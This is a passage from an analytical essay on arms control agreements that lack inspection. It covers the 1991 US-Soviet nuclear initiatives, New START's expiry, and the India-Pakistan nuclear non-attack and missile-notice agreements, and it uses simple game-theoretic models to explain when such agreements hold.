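| Tactical weapons on ships, submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Remove all, destroy many and store the rest | Remove all, destroy a third and store the rest |
| Bombs and missiles for other tactical aircraft | No promise, though NATO cut its stock in Europe by about half | Destroy half |
| Long-range bombers and missiles | Take bombers and 450 missiles off alert | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert |

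The promises were reciprocal unilateral measures, which each side announced on its own while expecting the other to take similar steps. The steps did not have to be equal. The Soviet Union had far more tactical weapons and promised to destroy more types of them, while the United States kept its aircraft bombs in Europe.

Bush announced in July 1992 that American forces had finished bringing home their ground-launched weapons, about 2,150 warheads, and removing tactical weapons from the fleet. Soviet and Russian forces moved their tactical weapons to Russia from the other republics, and the last ones left Ukraine in May 1992. NTI estimates that the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service and calls them the deepest nuclear reductions to date.

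That figure is uncertain, partly because outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 range from about 15,000 to nearly 22,000 weapons. "Out of service" also covers both dismantled warheads and warheads that were only moved to storage, which are easier to return to service.

### Why speed mattered more than inspection

The two countries had signed START I, their first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, in July 1991 after nine years of negotiations. A similar treaty on tactical weapons would have taken years, and by then Moscow might have lost control of some of them. A nuclear artillery shell fits in a truck, and some tactical weapons had weaker locks than long-range missiles. Washington worried less about Gorbachev cheating than about a local commander, a new government or a thief getting hold of a warhead.

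Inspecting the withdrawal would also have meant inspecting warheads, which neither military had ever allowed. Earlier treaties counted missiles, launchers and bombers, which are large and easier to identify. To confirm that a nuclear artillery shell had been eliminated, an inspector would have to enter a weapons store or a dismantling plant, and the shell's design is secret. The US Navy also objected because it refused to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons.

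Each side could also keep its promises without worrying much about whether the other was doing so. The United States no longer needed short-range missiles in Germany, where Soviet troops were leaving, and if the Soviets had hidden some artillery shells, the American ones would not have become useful again. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow's reasons for accepting closely matched Washington's. Small teams wrote both positions, and Koch told Sokov and Potter that the State Department joined the American effort only at the last moment.

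How much the initiatives added is open to question, because the Soviet military wanted its weapons out of the republics anyway and had started moving some before Bush spoke. But Gorbachev had little authority left by October 1991, and the American announcement made it easier for him to order such cuts without appearing to surrender. It also gave the new republics a reason to allow the removal, because it was now part of a joint reduction. The United States later paid for secure railway wagons and storage in Russia, which gave American officials a limited view of the process that the initiatives had not provided.

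Both sides kept the ability to reverse some of their measures. Sokov and Potter write that civilian officials in the Pentagon insisted on storing a significant share of the warheads for naval cruise missiles. The United States did not decide to retire these warheads until its 2010 nuclear policy review. Congress has since required the Pentagon to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy.

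Gorbachev's statement of October 1991 also included a one-year halt to nuclear tests. The United States stopped testing in September 1992, and its pause lasted for decades but has recently been in doubt. CBS News reported that Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon in October 2025 to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and that Vladimir Putin then asked his government for proposals on resuming Russian tests. In February 2026 a senior American diplomat, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secret nuclear explosions, which China denied, according to KSAT's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start* (2026). Such disputes are still possible because small underground tests are hard to identify, a problem that also held up the Geneva talks in 1959.

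### The dispute over Russian compliance

Russia told other governments in 2000 that it had nearly finished carrying out its promises. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely kept them. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that Russia had almost completed the reductions, and that because they were voluntary, it could not be accused of breaching an obligation.

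Neither government could prove its case, because they had not agreed on a starting number of weapons or exchanged data, and satellite images could not show what was inside a bunker. The United States also had no commission to which it could take a complaint. NTI describes the initiatives as politically but not legally binding, and impossible to verify.

American officials have in recent years estimated that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads. Even the higher figure is a small fraction of the Soviet stockpile, so most of the reduction seems to be real. But the reduction doesn't show that Russia kept each promise, because it would have had to retire many aging warheads anyway. Russia has also built new missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and an observer who sees one leave its base can't tell which kind it is carrying. In 2023 Russia announced that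 it was placing tactical weapons in Belarus, which had sent its Soviet ones to Russia in 1992.

The two governments never negotiated a treaty on tactical nuclear weapons, although leaving the details for later had seemed sensible in 1991. In February 2026 DiNanno gave Russia's remaining tactical arsenal as one reason why the United States should not extend New START, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

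### New START and Putin's offer

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It provided for inspections and regular exchanges of data. Russia stopped both in 2023, though the two governments said they were still observing the limits. For its last three years, the treaty was therefore a promise of restraint without inspections.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told reporters in October that this sounded like a good idea, but his government gave no formal answer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it a bad deal that was being "grossly violated" and said he wanted a new, modernised treaty. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, insisted that China should be included, and DiNanno described the expiry as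 the end of American "unilateral restraint".

For a few days, an informal agreement between the two governments seemed possible. Axios reported that their negotiators, in Abu Dhabi for talks on Ukraine, had discussed observing the limits for at least six months. In a podcast recorded that week, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) described this as a reported handshake deal and saw little agreement on what might replace the treaty. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, said it was hard to imagine any informal extension in this area, but confirmed that both sides saw a need to start talks soon.

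Russia's Foreign Ministry had said that the country no longer considered itself bound, but on 11 February the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Putin's moratorium remained in effect as long as the United States did not exceed the limits. Free Malaysia Today's *Russia says will stick to nuclear weapons limits if US does* (2026) describes this as backtracking. The conditional promise resembles the Soviet promise of 1959 not to test until another country did. The United States has made no matching promise.

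The United States and Russia can use satellites to count each other's missile silos, submarines and bombers. Satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile, and both countries have spare warheads in storage that they could load onto missiles already in service. Loading them would be quicker than building new missiles and much harder to see. Russia has one advantage in monitoring, because Congress debates American nuclear spending in public. Without inspections or data exchanges, outsiders can't establish whether either country has stayed below 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

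The two governments have since disagreed about who is to blame. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, said the United States had refused an extension because it was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", by which he probably meant those spare warheads. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his remark in *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). On 5 August, six months after the treaty expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited a source who said that there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

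Putin nevertheless said on 1 October that Russia was ready to return to talks. Vedomosti's *Рябков: Россия не видит условий для диалога с США по стратстабильности* (2026) reports that Moscow had received no answer to its proposals by 20 October and contacts were limited to occasional meetings at international events. On 19 October, Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping in China the following month, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026).

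At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump opened by proposing that the three powers discuss cutting their arsenals, and Xi called for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons, according to Infobae's *El texto completo de la "Declaración sobre la paz"* (2026). The leaders' declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), states that the dialogue they announced will also cover the spread of nuclear weapons. It does not mention the New START limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and that Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

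The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told journalists that there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China, Kommersant reported. He also wanted any talks to cover everything that affects the strategic balance, including new military technologies, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). Putin's original offer was for one year, ending on 5 February 2027.

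## India and Pakistan: the non-attack agreement and missile notices

India and Pakistan have kept their non-attack agreement for much longer than Washington and Moscow kept their test moratorium. Since 1991 the agreement has forbidden each country to attack the other's nuclear plants, and every 1 January they exchange lists of the plants' locations. Neither can inspect the other's sites or check its list. In 2005 they agreed to notify each other before ballistic missile tests, and in 2007 they agreed to report nuclear weapon accidents. India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, and neither of these later agreements clearly applied.

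### The fear of air strikes in the 1980s

In June 1981 Israeli jets bombed Osirak, an unfinished research reactor in Iraq. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) traces Pakistan's interest in a non-attack agreement to this raid. At the time, Pakistan was building up uranium enrichment at Kahuta, near Islamabad. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) reports that after the raid Pakistan received intelligence from several sources that India might bomb its enrichment plants, alone or with Israeli or Soviet help.

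At a meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart, Raja Ramanna, that Pakistan would respond to an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Bombay. After another report of an attack plan in 1984, Pakistan deployed its new American F-16 fighters where American satellites could see them. India feared that Pakistan would use the same aircraft against Indian reactors. Both countries had nuclear plants near large cities, so a raid could have spread radioactive material among millions of people.

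On 17 December 1985 Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, and India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. The Reagan administration encouraged them to put the promise in writing, and hoped that limits on both countries' weapons programmes would follow. Negotiators held three rounds of talks between 1986 and 1988. During that period a huge Indian military exercise, Brasstacks, revived Pakistani fears of an attack.

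The main dispute was over a clause Pakistan wanted on regular contacts about how the agreement was working. Indian negotiators suspected that Pakistan would use the clause to introduce mutual inspections, which it had long proposed. The Pakistanis denied this but gave up the clause to get an agreement. India's resistance to inspection therefore also left the agreement without regular meetings like those American and Soviet naval officers found so useful.

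### What the 1988 agreement requires

The two foreign secretaries signed the agreement in Islamabad on 31 December 1988, during a summit between Gandhi and Pakistan's new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto. The text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), has only three articles.

Article 1 forbids "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other country. It also forbids encouraging such an action or taking part in it indirectly, which mattered to Pakistan because it feared that India would work with Israel. The wording seems broad enough to cover sabotage and cyberattacks as well as bombing, though Mehmood would like the two governments to say so.

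The protected sites include reactors, plants that make fuel, enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and any other installation that holds nuclear material. The agreement's text does not distinguish between civilian and military facilities, although the Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* describes it as covering civilian ones. Among nuclear sites, the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect only power stations, and they list conditions under which that protection ends.

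Under Article 2, each government must give the other the latitude and longitude of its nuclear sites every 1 January, and again whenever there is a change. The agreement entered into force on 27 January 1991. It has no inspectors, commission or complaints procedure.

Bombing a reactor would obviously breach Article 1, and the attacked government could retaliate in kind. Compliance with Article 2 is much harder to check, because a government that leaves a secret plant off its list can expect the omission to go undetected.

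### Thirty-five exchanges

India and Pakistan first exchanged lists of their nuclear installations on 1 January 1992. Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) quotes the Indian foreign ministry's statement that the January 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row.

After seven years in force, the agreement had not ended Pakistan's fear of attack. Early on 28 May 1998, the day of its first nuclear tests, Pakistan warned India's envoy in Islamabad of the consequences of any strike on its nuclear sites. It had received intelligence reports of a planned attack by India and Israel, though the American government judged an attack unlikely. India replied that it would keep to its agreements and named the 1988 one, which gave it a specific promise to repeat.

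The two countries fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in the summer of 1999 and exchanged lists as usual the following January. In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, and both armies began massing on the border. India and Pakistan still exchanged lists on 1 January 2002, less than three weeks after the attack.

The fighting of May 2025 severely tested the agreement again. India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and over the next four days each side struck air bases in the other's territory. Rumours spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills, near one of these bases. An Indian air marshal denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had released radiation. There is no good evidence that either country attacked a nuclear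 installation, although the absence of a radiation release does not rule out a strike nearby.

Relations between India and Pakistan were still frozen at the end of 2025, according to RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026). India had suspended the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, a river-sharing agreement much more elaborate than the nuclear one, with a standing commission and a procedure for settling disputes. Yet on 1 January 2026 diplomats exchanged the nuclear lists simultaneously in New Delhi and Islamabad.

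This record is impressive, but timing helped. The wars of 1999 and 2025 both began and ended between two exchanges, so neither government had to hand over a list while its forces were fighting the other's. The closest they came was in January 2002, when they exchanged lists while their armies were mobilising.

### Lists that neither side can check

Doubts about the lists began with the first exchange. On 8 January 1992 a news agency cited anonymous Pakistani officials who said India had left out some important sites. Neither government confirmed the report, and neither has ever publicly accused the other of breaking Article 2. Akhtar and Neog, a Pakistani and an Indian scholar, conclude that no outsider can tell whether the lists are complete, because both governments keep them secret.

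Mehmood argues that an incomplete list would not break the agreement, since Article 2 does not say that the list must include every site. This is a generous reading, because Article 2 requires each side to give the location of "its nuclear installations and facilities", which Article 1 defines very broadly. The *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, likewise describes the duty as covering the sites that fall within the definition. Mehmood is probably right about the practice, though. Each government seems to choose what to list, and each tolerates the other doing so because it wants the same freedom.

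The lists are also vague about location. Only those of January 1999 have become public, and they give positions in degrees and minutes, without seconds. One minute of latitude is nearly two kilometres. After allowing for other imprecision, Mehmood estimates that a listed site could lie anywhere in a circle with a radius of three to six kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the lists give the position of a nearby town.

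A list accurate only to a few kilometres is of little use for aiming a missile at a building, which weakens the objection that the exchange helps an enemy plan a surprise attack. But it is also less useful for preventing accidental strikes. Mehmood presumes that both militaries load the coordinates into their weapons systems as places not to hit, but he cannot confirm this because war plans are secret. Even if they do, a pilot would need other information to know where a plant's boundary was.

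An incomplete list may still be useful. Attacks on large power reactors would endanger the population most, and these reactors are impossible to hide, so a government loses nothing by listing them. The other side then can't claim after an attack that it mistook the plant for an ordinary factory. The exchange is also acceptable to both militaries because they can leave out secret weapons sites. India would almost certainly have refused to sign an agreement that required a complete and verified list.

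This arrangement leaves uncertainty about sites missing from the lists. Article 1 protects "any" nuclear installation, listed or not, but an air force can't avoid a site it doesn't know about. If it hit one by mistake, its government could reply that it had not been notified of the site. The rumours about the Kirana Hills show how this might happen, since a secret weapons store is the kind of site a government would leave off its list.

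### The notice agreements of 2005 and 2007

India and Pakistan signed an agreement on missile tests in Islamabad on 3 October 2005. The official text, *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2005), requires each country to notify the other of every flight test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile, whether launched from land or sea. The notice must arrive at least three days before a five-day launch window opens. It goes through the foreign ministries and embassies, and the country that receives it must keep it confidential.

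The agreement also restricts where missiles can be tested. The launch site and flight path must be at least 40 kilometres from both the border and the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. The planned impact area must be at least 75 kilometres from both.

The standard notice form gives the dates of the launch window and a statement that the test respects the distance rules, but not the type of missile, the launch site or the impact area. The American–Soviet launch agreement of 1988 required notice of both the launch area and the impact area. The 2005 India–Pakistan agreement does not cover cruise missiles, missiles launched from aircraft or air defence missiles. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that India tested two air defence missiles on the day of the signing.

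The 2007 agreement, signed in New Delhi on 21 February, covers accidents with nuclear weapons. It borrows heavily from the American–Soviet agreement of 1971, including the promise that each side will maintain its safeguards "as it deems necessary". Each government must immediately report an accident that could cause harmful fallout for both countries or create a risk of nuclear war. As in the 1971 agreement, the government that had the accident decides whether it was serious enough to report.

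The agreement names two hotlines for urgent messages, one between the foreign secretaries and one between the directors general of military operations. It does not cover accidents at power plants or with conventional weapons. Each term lasts five years. The two governments extended the agreement in 2012 and again in 2017, when the existing term ended on 20 February, according to the Indian High Commission in Islamabad. The next term ended in February 2022, about two weeks before the missile accident, so the agreement was in force that March only if they had renewed it again.

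### The missile of 9 March 2022

At 6:43 p.m. Pakistani time on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air force detected a fast object over northern India. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs its flight from official statements. The object travelled south-west at two and a half to three times the speed of sound, turned north-west and crossed the border three minutes later. It crashed at 6:50 p.m. near the town of Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, damaging some property but injuring no one.

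The object was almost certainly a BrahMos, a cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It carried no warhead. Pakistan suspended all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and reportedly put frontline air bases on high alert. Sameer Lalwani, writing for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), mentions later reports that Pakistan had prepared a retaliatory strike but held back.

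Pakistan's military described the flight at a press conference on the evening of 10 March, and the government protested to India. India first commented publicly on 11 March, two days after the launch, and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistani officials said that India had not told them through the military hotline or any other channel. An anonymous Indian source claimed that Pakistan had received word before the press conference. The Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank, replied in *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation* that no official Indian statement mentions such a message, and asked India to publish its time and recipient.

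In *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch* (War on the Rocks), political scientist Christopher Clary suggests two reasons for India's silence. India may have hoped that Pakistan would not notice the missile or find the debris, which could reveal military secrets. It may also not have known at first where the missile had gone. India's defence minister told parliament that it was "later learnt" that the missile had landed in Pakistan, but did not say how much later.

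Several arrangements might have applied:

| Arrangement | What it covers | Position on 9 March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 airspace agreement | Accidental violations of the other side's airspace | India apparently broke its duty to report "without delay", in Clary's view |
| 2005 agreement | Planned tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | Did not apply to a cruise missile or an unplanned launch |
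| 2007 agreement | Accidents with nuclear weapons | Probably did not apply to an unarmed missile, even if still in force |
| Military hotline | Urgent contact between the armies | Available, but India did not use it, according to Pakistan |
| Foreign secretaries' hotline | Urgent contact between the governments | The same |

The 1991 agreement fits the accident best, but its title refers to military aircraft, so India could have argued that it did not cover a missile.

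In *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, Kimball (2022) contrasts the two-day delay with the 72 hours' advance notice that the 2005 agreement requires. That agreement would not have helped even if it had covered cruise missiles, because an accidental launch cannot be announced in advance. Clary supports adding cruise missile tests to the agreement, but accepts that this would probably not have prevented the launch.

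India has its own reason for keeping cruise missiles out of the 2005 agreement. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) explains that it was for missiles that mainly carry nuclear warheads. India presents the BrahMos as a conventional weapon, and including it would blur that distinction. Pakistan has cruise missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, and a Pakistani official described the BrahMos as nuclear-capable too. A 2017 American intelligence report lists it as conventional. An air defence crew with four minutes to react can't tell from a radar screen whether the missile is conventional or nuclear.

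A prompt call could have shortened the alert and made India's account more believable, though it would not have stopped the missile, which was in the air for less than seven minutes by Pakistan's count. The Pakistani bases reportedly stayed on alert until 14 March, three days after India's statement, so the late explanation did not immediately reassure Pakistan.

Indian officials also changed their explanation, first blaming a technical fault and then human error. In August 2022 India dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Pakistan called this inadequate and demanded a joint investigation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. The following month Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who had headed the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces, claimed that "the launch was no accident", as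 quoted in The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*.

Kidwai's claim is hard to believe. In South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell*, O'Donnell points out that there were none of the Indian troop movements or intercepted communications one would expect before an attack. India also had little to gain from firing a single unarmed missile at a place with no military value. But India kept its inquiry to itself, so it had no agreed way to prove its case to Pakistan.

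The accident led to no new agreement. The Stimson Center article argues that the accident did too little harm to force one, and that India did not want to appear to accept Pakistan's criticism. A ceasefire in Kashmir had held for a year, which made Pakistan more willing to believe that the flight was accidental. During the crisis of February 2019, when the two air forces fought over Kashmir and India threatened missile strikes, Pakistan could have mistaken the same flight for the start of those strikes.

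### Ritual or restraint

Critics, among them the nuclear policy analyst Toby Dalton, regard the yearly exchange of lists as mostly symbolic. They argue that the fear of retaliation protects the plants now that both countries have nuclear weapons. Satellites can also find most large sites without a list. The absence of attacks since 1988 is weak evidence that the agreement works, because neither country had attacked the other's plants before then.

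Mehmood replies that satellite images of a nuclear plant don't come with a promise not to attack it. He also argues that the legal ban slows a decision to attack, because commanders need the government's permission to treat a nuclear plant as an ordinary target. Both countries seem to have relaxed the air defences around their plants after 1988, although he infers this without figures. When other contacts have stopped in a crisis, the exchange still lets each government tell the other that some limits remain.

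This last argument is the most persuasive. Handing over a list takes almost no effort, so it reveals much less about a government's intentions than refusing would, especially after 35 exchanges. A refusal would give the other side reason to check its defences, and the fixed date makes one easy to notice. The exchange is therefore a ritual, but it gives an early warning if either government stops valuing the non-attack promise.

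However, the exchange did not get the two governments into the habit of calling each other in an emergency. Every January officials carry out a routine task on a date they know in advance, whereas in March 2022 someone in India had to decide within minutes or hours whether to admit an embarrassing mistake to a rival. The hotline was not the obstacle. On 10 May 2025, according to India's foreign secretary, Pakistan's director general of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart and the two agreed to stop the fighting. Both governments wanted that call, but in 2022 only Pakistan needed one.

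India and Pakistan recognised in a memorandum of February 1999 that they needed a joint body to review how their agreements were working. They discussed it between 2004 and 2008 but never set it up, so when Pakistan asked for a joint investigation in 2022, the two militaries had no regular forum for examining what had happened.

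## When agreements without inspection hold

An agreement without inspection has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond if that party broke it. That preference depends largely on what a party can gain by breaking the agreement in secret and how long the violation stays secret.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose two countries, A and B, have promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and for now only their order matters.

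| | B gives notice | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives notice** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A stays silent** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its promise to give notice, A does best by keeping its own. A gets 3 for giving notice and 2 for staying silent, because B might mistake an unexplained accident for an attack. The danger is that A will mistrust B and expect it to stay silent. A then does better by staying silent too, which gets it 1, than by reporting its own embarrassing accidents without hearing about B's, which gets it 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each party mainly needs assurance that the other will take part. Regular messages can provide that assurance, and an inspector would add little.

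Now suppose that the promise is not to develop a certain weapon, and that either country could develop it in secret.

| | B holds back | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are the same as before, except that a country that cheats while the other keeps its promise now gets 5 instead of 2. Cheating is then the better choice whatever the other country does, because it brings 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps its promise and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats too. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gets 1 if both cheat but could have had 3 if both had kept their promises.

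The wording of a promise does not determine which table applies. If Moscow valued the secrecy of its 1983 false alarm more than it feared a misunderstanding, the second table applied, even though the 1971 agreement required it only to give notice. A government gains much less by trying to conceal a long-range missile test, because the other side's sensors will probably detect the launch anyway.

### How long a breach stays hidden

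Countries deal with each other repeatedly, so a cheater also has to consider what happens after discovery. Suppose the other country discovers the breach after k periods, and both then abandon the agreement for good. A country's payoff per period is T while it cheats undetected, R under mutual restraint, and P once both have abandoned the agreement, where T > R > P. The weight d, between 0 and 1, is how much the country values the next period's payoff compared with this one's.

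Keeping the agreement is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

Cheating brings T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth

T(1 − dᵏ) / (1 − d) + dᵏP / (1 − d)

Restraint holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − dᵏ(T − P), and rearranging gives

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In the second table T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. The country will hold back if d is at least 0.50 when discovery takes one period, 0.84 when it takes four and 0.94 when it takes twelve. In the first table T is only 2, which makes the right-hand side negative, so any d is high enough.

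The term dᵏ is the weight the country gives to the first period after discovery. If a period is a month and discovery takes a year, the country has to care about its position a year from now at least half as much as about its position today. A stable government may find this easy if it expects the agreement to still matter by then. Doubt about that lowers d, so leaders who expect to lose office, or expect their rival to withdraw soon, have less reason to hold back now.

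The lag, k, has to include the time the injured country needs to respond. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* defines it this way in a similar model. For Soviet leaders deciding in 1961 whether to resume testing, k was therefore close to the eight months the United States needed to begin its own atmospheric tests, however quickly it detected the Soviet tests.

### Where the model fails

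The formula assumes that a cheater loses its advantage soon after discovery. Suppose instead that it keeps some of the advantage for good, and call its payoff after discovery W. Putting W in place of P gives the lowest d at which restraint holds:

| Periods before discovery | W = 1 (no lasting advantage) | W = 2 | W = 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | No value below 1 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | No value below 1 |
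| 12 | 0.94 | 0.97 | No value below 1 |

Once W reaches R, the payoff from mutual restraint, a country gains by cheating even if the other country finds out after a single period. The other country would have to discover and stop the breach before the cheater secured its advantage.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. He thinks such an agreement is plausible if neither country expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. But if a large enough lead would be decisive, the country in front has no reason to give up the element of surprise. It would also be too late to discover an undeclared run once the developer had trained the model and copied it. Nobody knows whether a lead would be decisive, and the two governments may disagree about it, which would be enough to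 prevent an agreement.

The model also assumes that the injured country detects every breach and never mistakes innocent activity for one. If its sensors sometimes raise false alarms, it may punish a partner that has complied, which gives the partner less reason to keep complying. The threat of punishment must also be credible. Abandoning the agreement lowers the injured country's payoff from 3 to 1, so after a small breach it may prefer to complain and stay in the agreement. If the other country expects this, the threat does little to deter small breaches.

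The formula applies to an agreement already in place. Fearon finds that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to keep but can be harder to reach. If the terms will last for decades, each state has more to gain by holding out for better ones.

### When inspection gives too much away

Where a state could gain by cheating secretly, inspection could help others detect it sooner. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often do without inspection. In their model, a rival monitors a state that might arm. The rival must learn enough to detect cheating, but not so much that it could use the information to win a war or an arms race. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. If the rival needs more access to be reassured than the other state can safely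 allow, they can't agree on inspection.

Coe and Vaynman use the term "closed deal" for an agreement that each side monitors only with its own intelligence. With the symbols changed to avoid confusion with those above, their condition for a closed deal is

d[q + s(1 − q)]V ≥ dqG − c

Here q is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in one period, and s is the chance that the rival spots a programme that has not yet succeeded. V is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance. G is what the cheater gains from the new weapons, compared with what it would get if caught, and c is the cost of the programme. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

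For example, suppose q is one in ten and the cost is zero. If the rival has a one in five chance of spotting the programme, the reward must be worth at least 36 per cent of the gain from the weapons. If that chance falls to one in twenty, the minimum rises to 69 per cent. Large, slow projects such as warships are easier to spot than small ones that look like civilian work, so they are easier to limit without inspectors.

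The naval treaties signed in Washington and London between the world wars are Coe and Vaynman's main example of closed deals. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on them. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. Inspectors might have helped, but Britain did not want them to see how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

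Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, are much less impressed by the Washington treaty. Two American aircraft carriers displaced close to 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent over its announced size. They also cite the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 per cent heavier than Japan had announced. Japan had left the treaty system before it began building the ship in 1937, so the *Yamato* is a poor example of a breach, but it shows how much a navy could conceal. Foreign observers could count ships far more reliably than they could measure them, just as satellites can now count missiles more reliably than the warheads inside them.

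A state may fear giving inspectors access for reasons unrelated to the banned weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but Saddam Hussein went on obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also handled his personal security, so inspections could have exposed his security arrangements to the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided if inspections had not threatened his security. That is hard to know, since the United States had other quarrels with him, but their explanation of the obstruction is convincing.

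Careful design can sometimes reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy, as it did in the INF Treaty. Early in the talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. American officials later devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. However, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI can make monitoring easier but also more useful for espionage, so a state may have more to fear from allowing it.

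### The Biological Weapons Convention

States sometimes ban weapons that they can neither inspect nor observe from a distance. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the treaty relies on national commitments and voluntary exchanges of information. Its members hold review conferences and deal with suspected violations through consultation, but they have no formal inspection process.

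The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States asked for an explanation under the treaty's consultation clause, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described its work. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

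The Soviet government could hide so much because biological weapons work looks like ordinary industry. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, which can make beer, vaccines or weapons. The treaty also permits work with dangerous microbes for medicine and defence, so an outsider who learned what a laboratory was growing would still have to find out why.

Fourteen years passed between the treaty's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. With the payoffs in the second table and a period of one year, restraint requires a d of about 0.95 when cheating takes that long to detect. A patient government might have a d that high. But the formula assumes that exposure ends the agreement, and here it did not. The United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969 and had no wish to restart it, so Moscow risked embarrassment more than retaliation. Ken Alibek,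 a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, recalled believing that the Americans had a secret programme too. Baker found the same fear of a rival's cheating in his study of nuclear verification, and the treaty had no means of correcting it.

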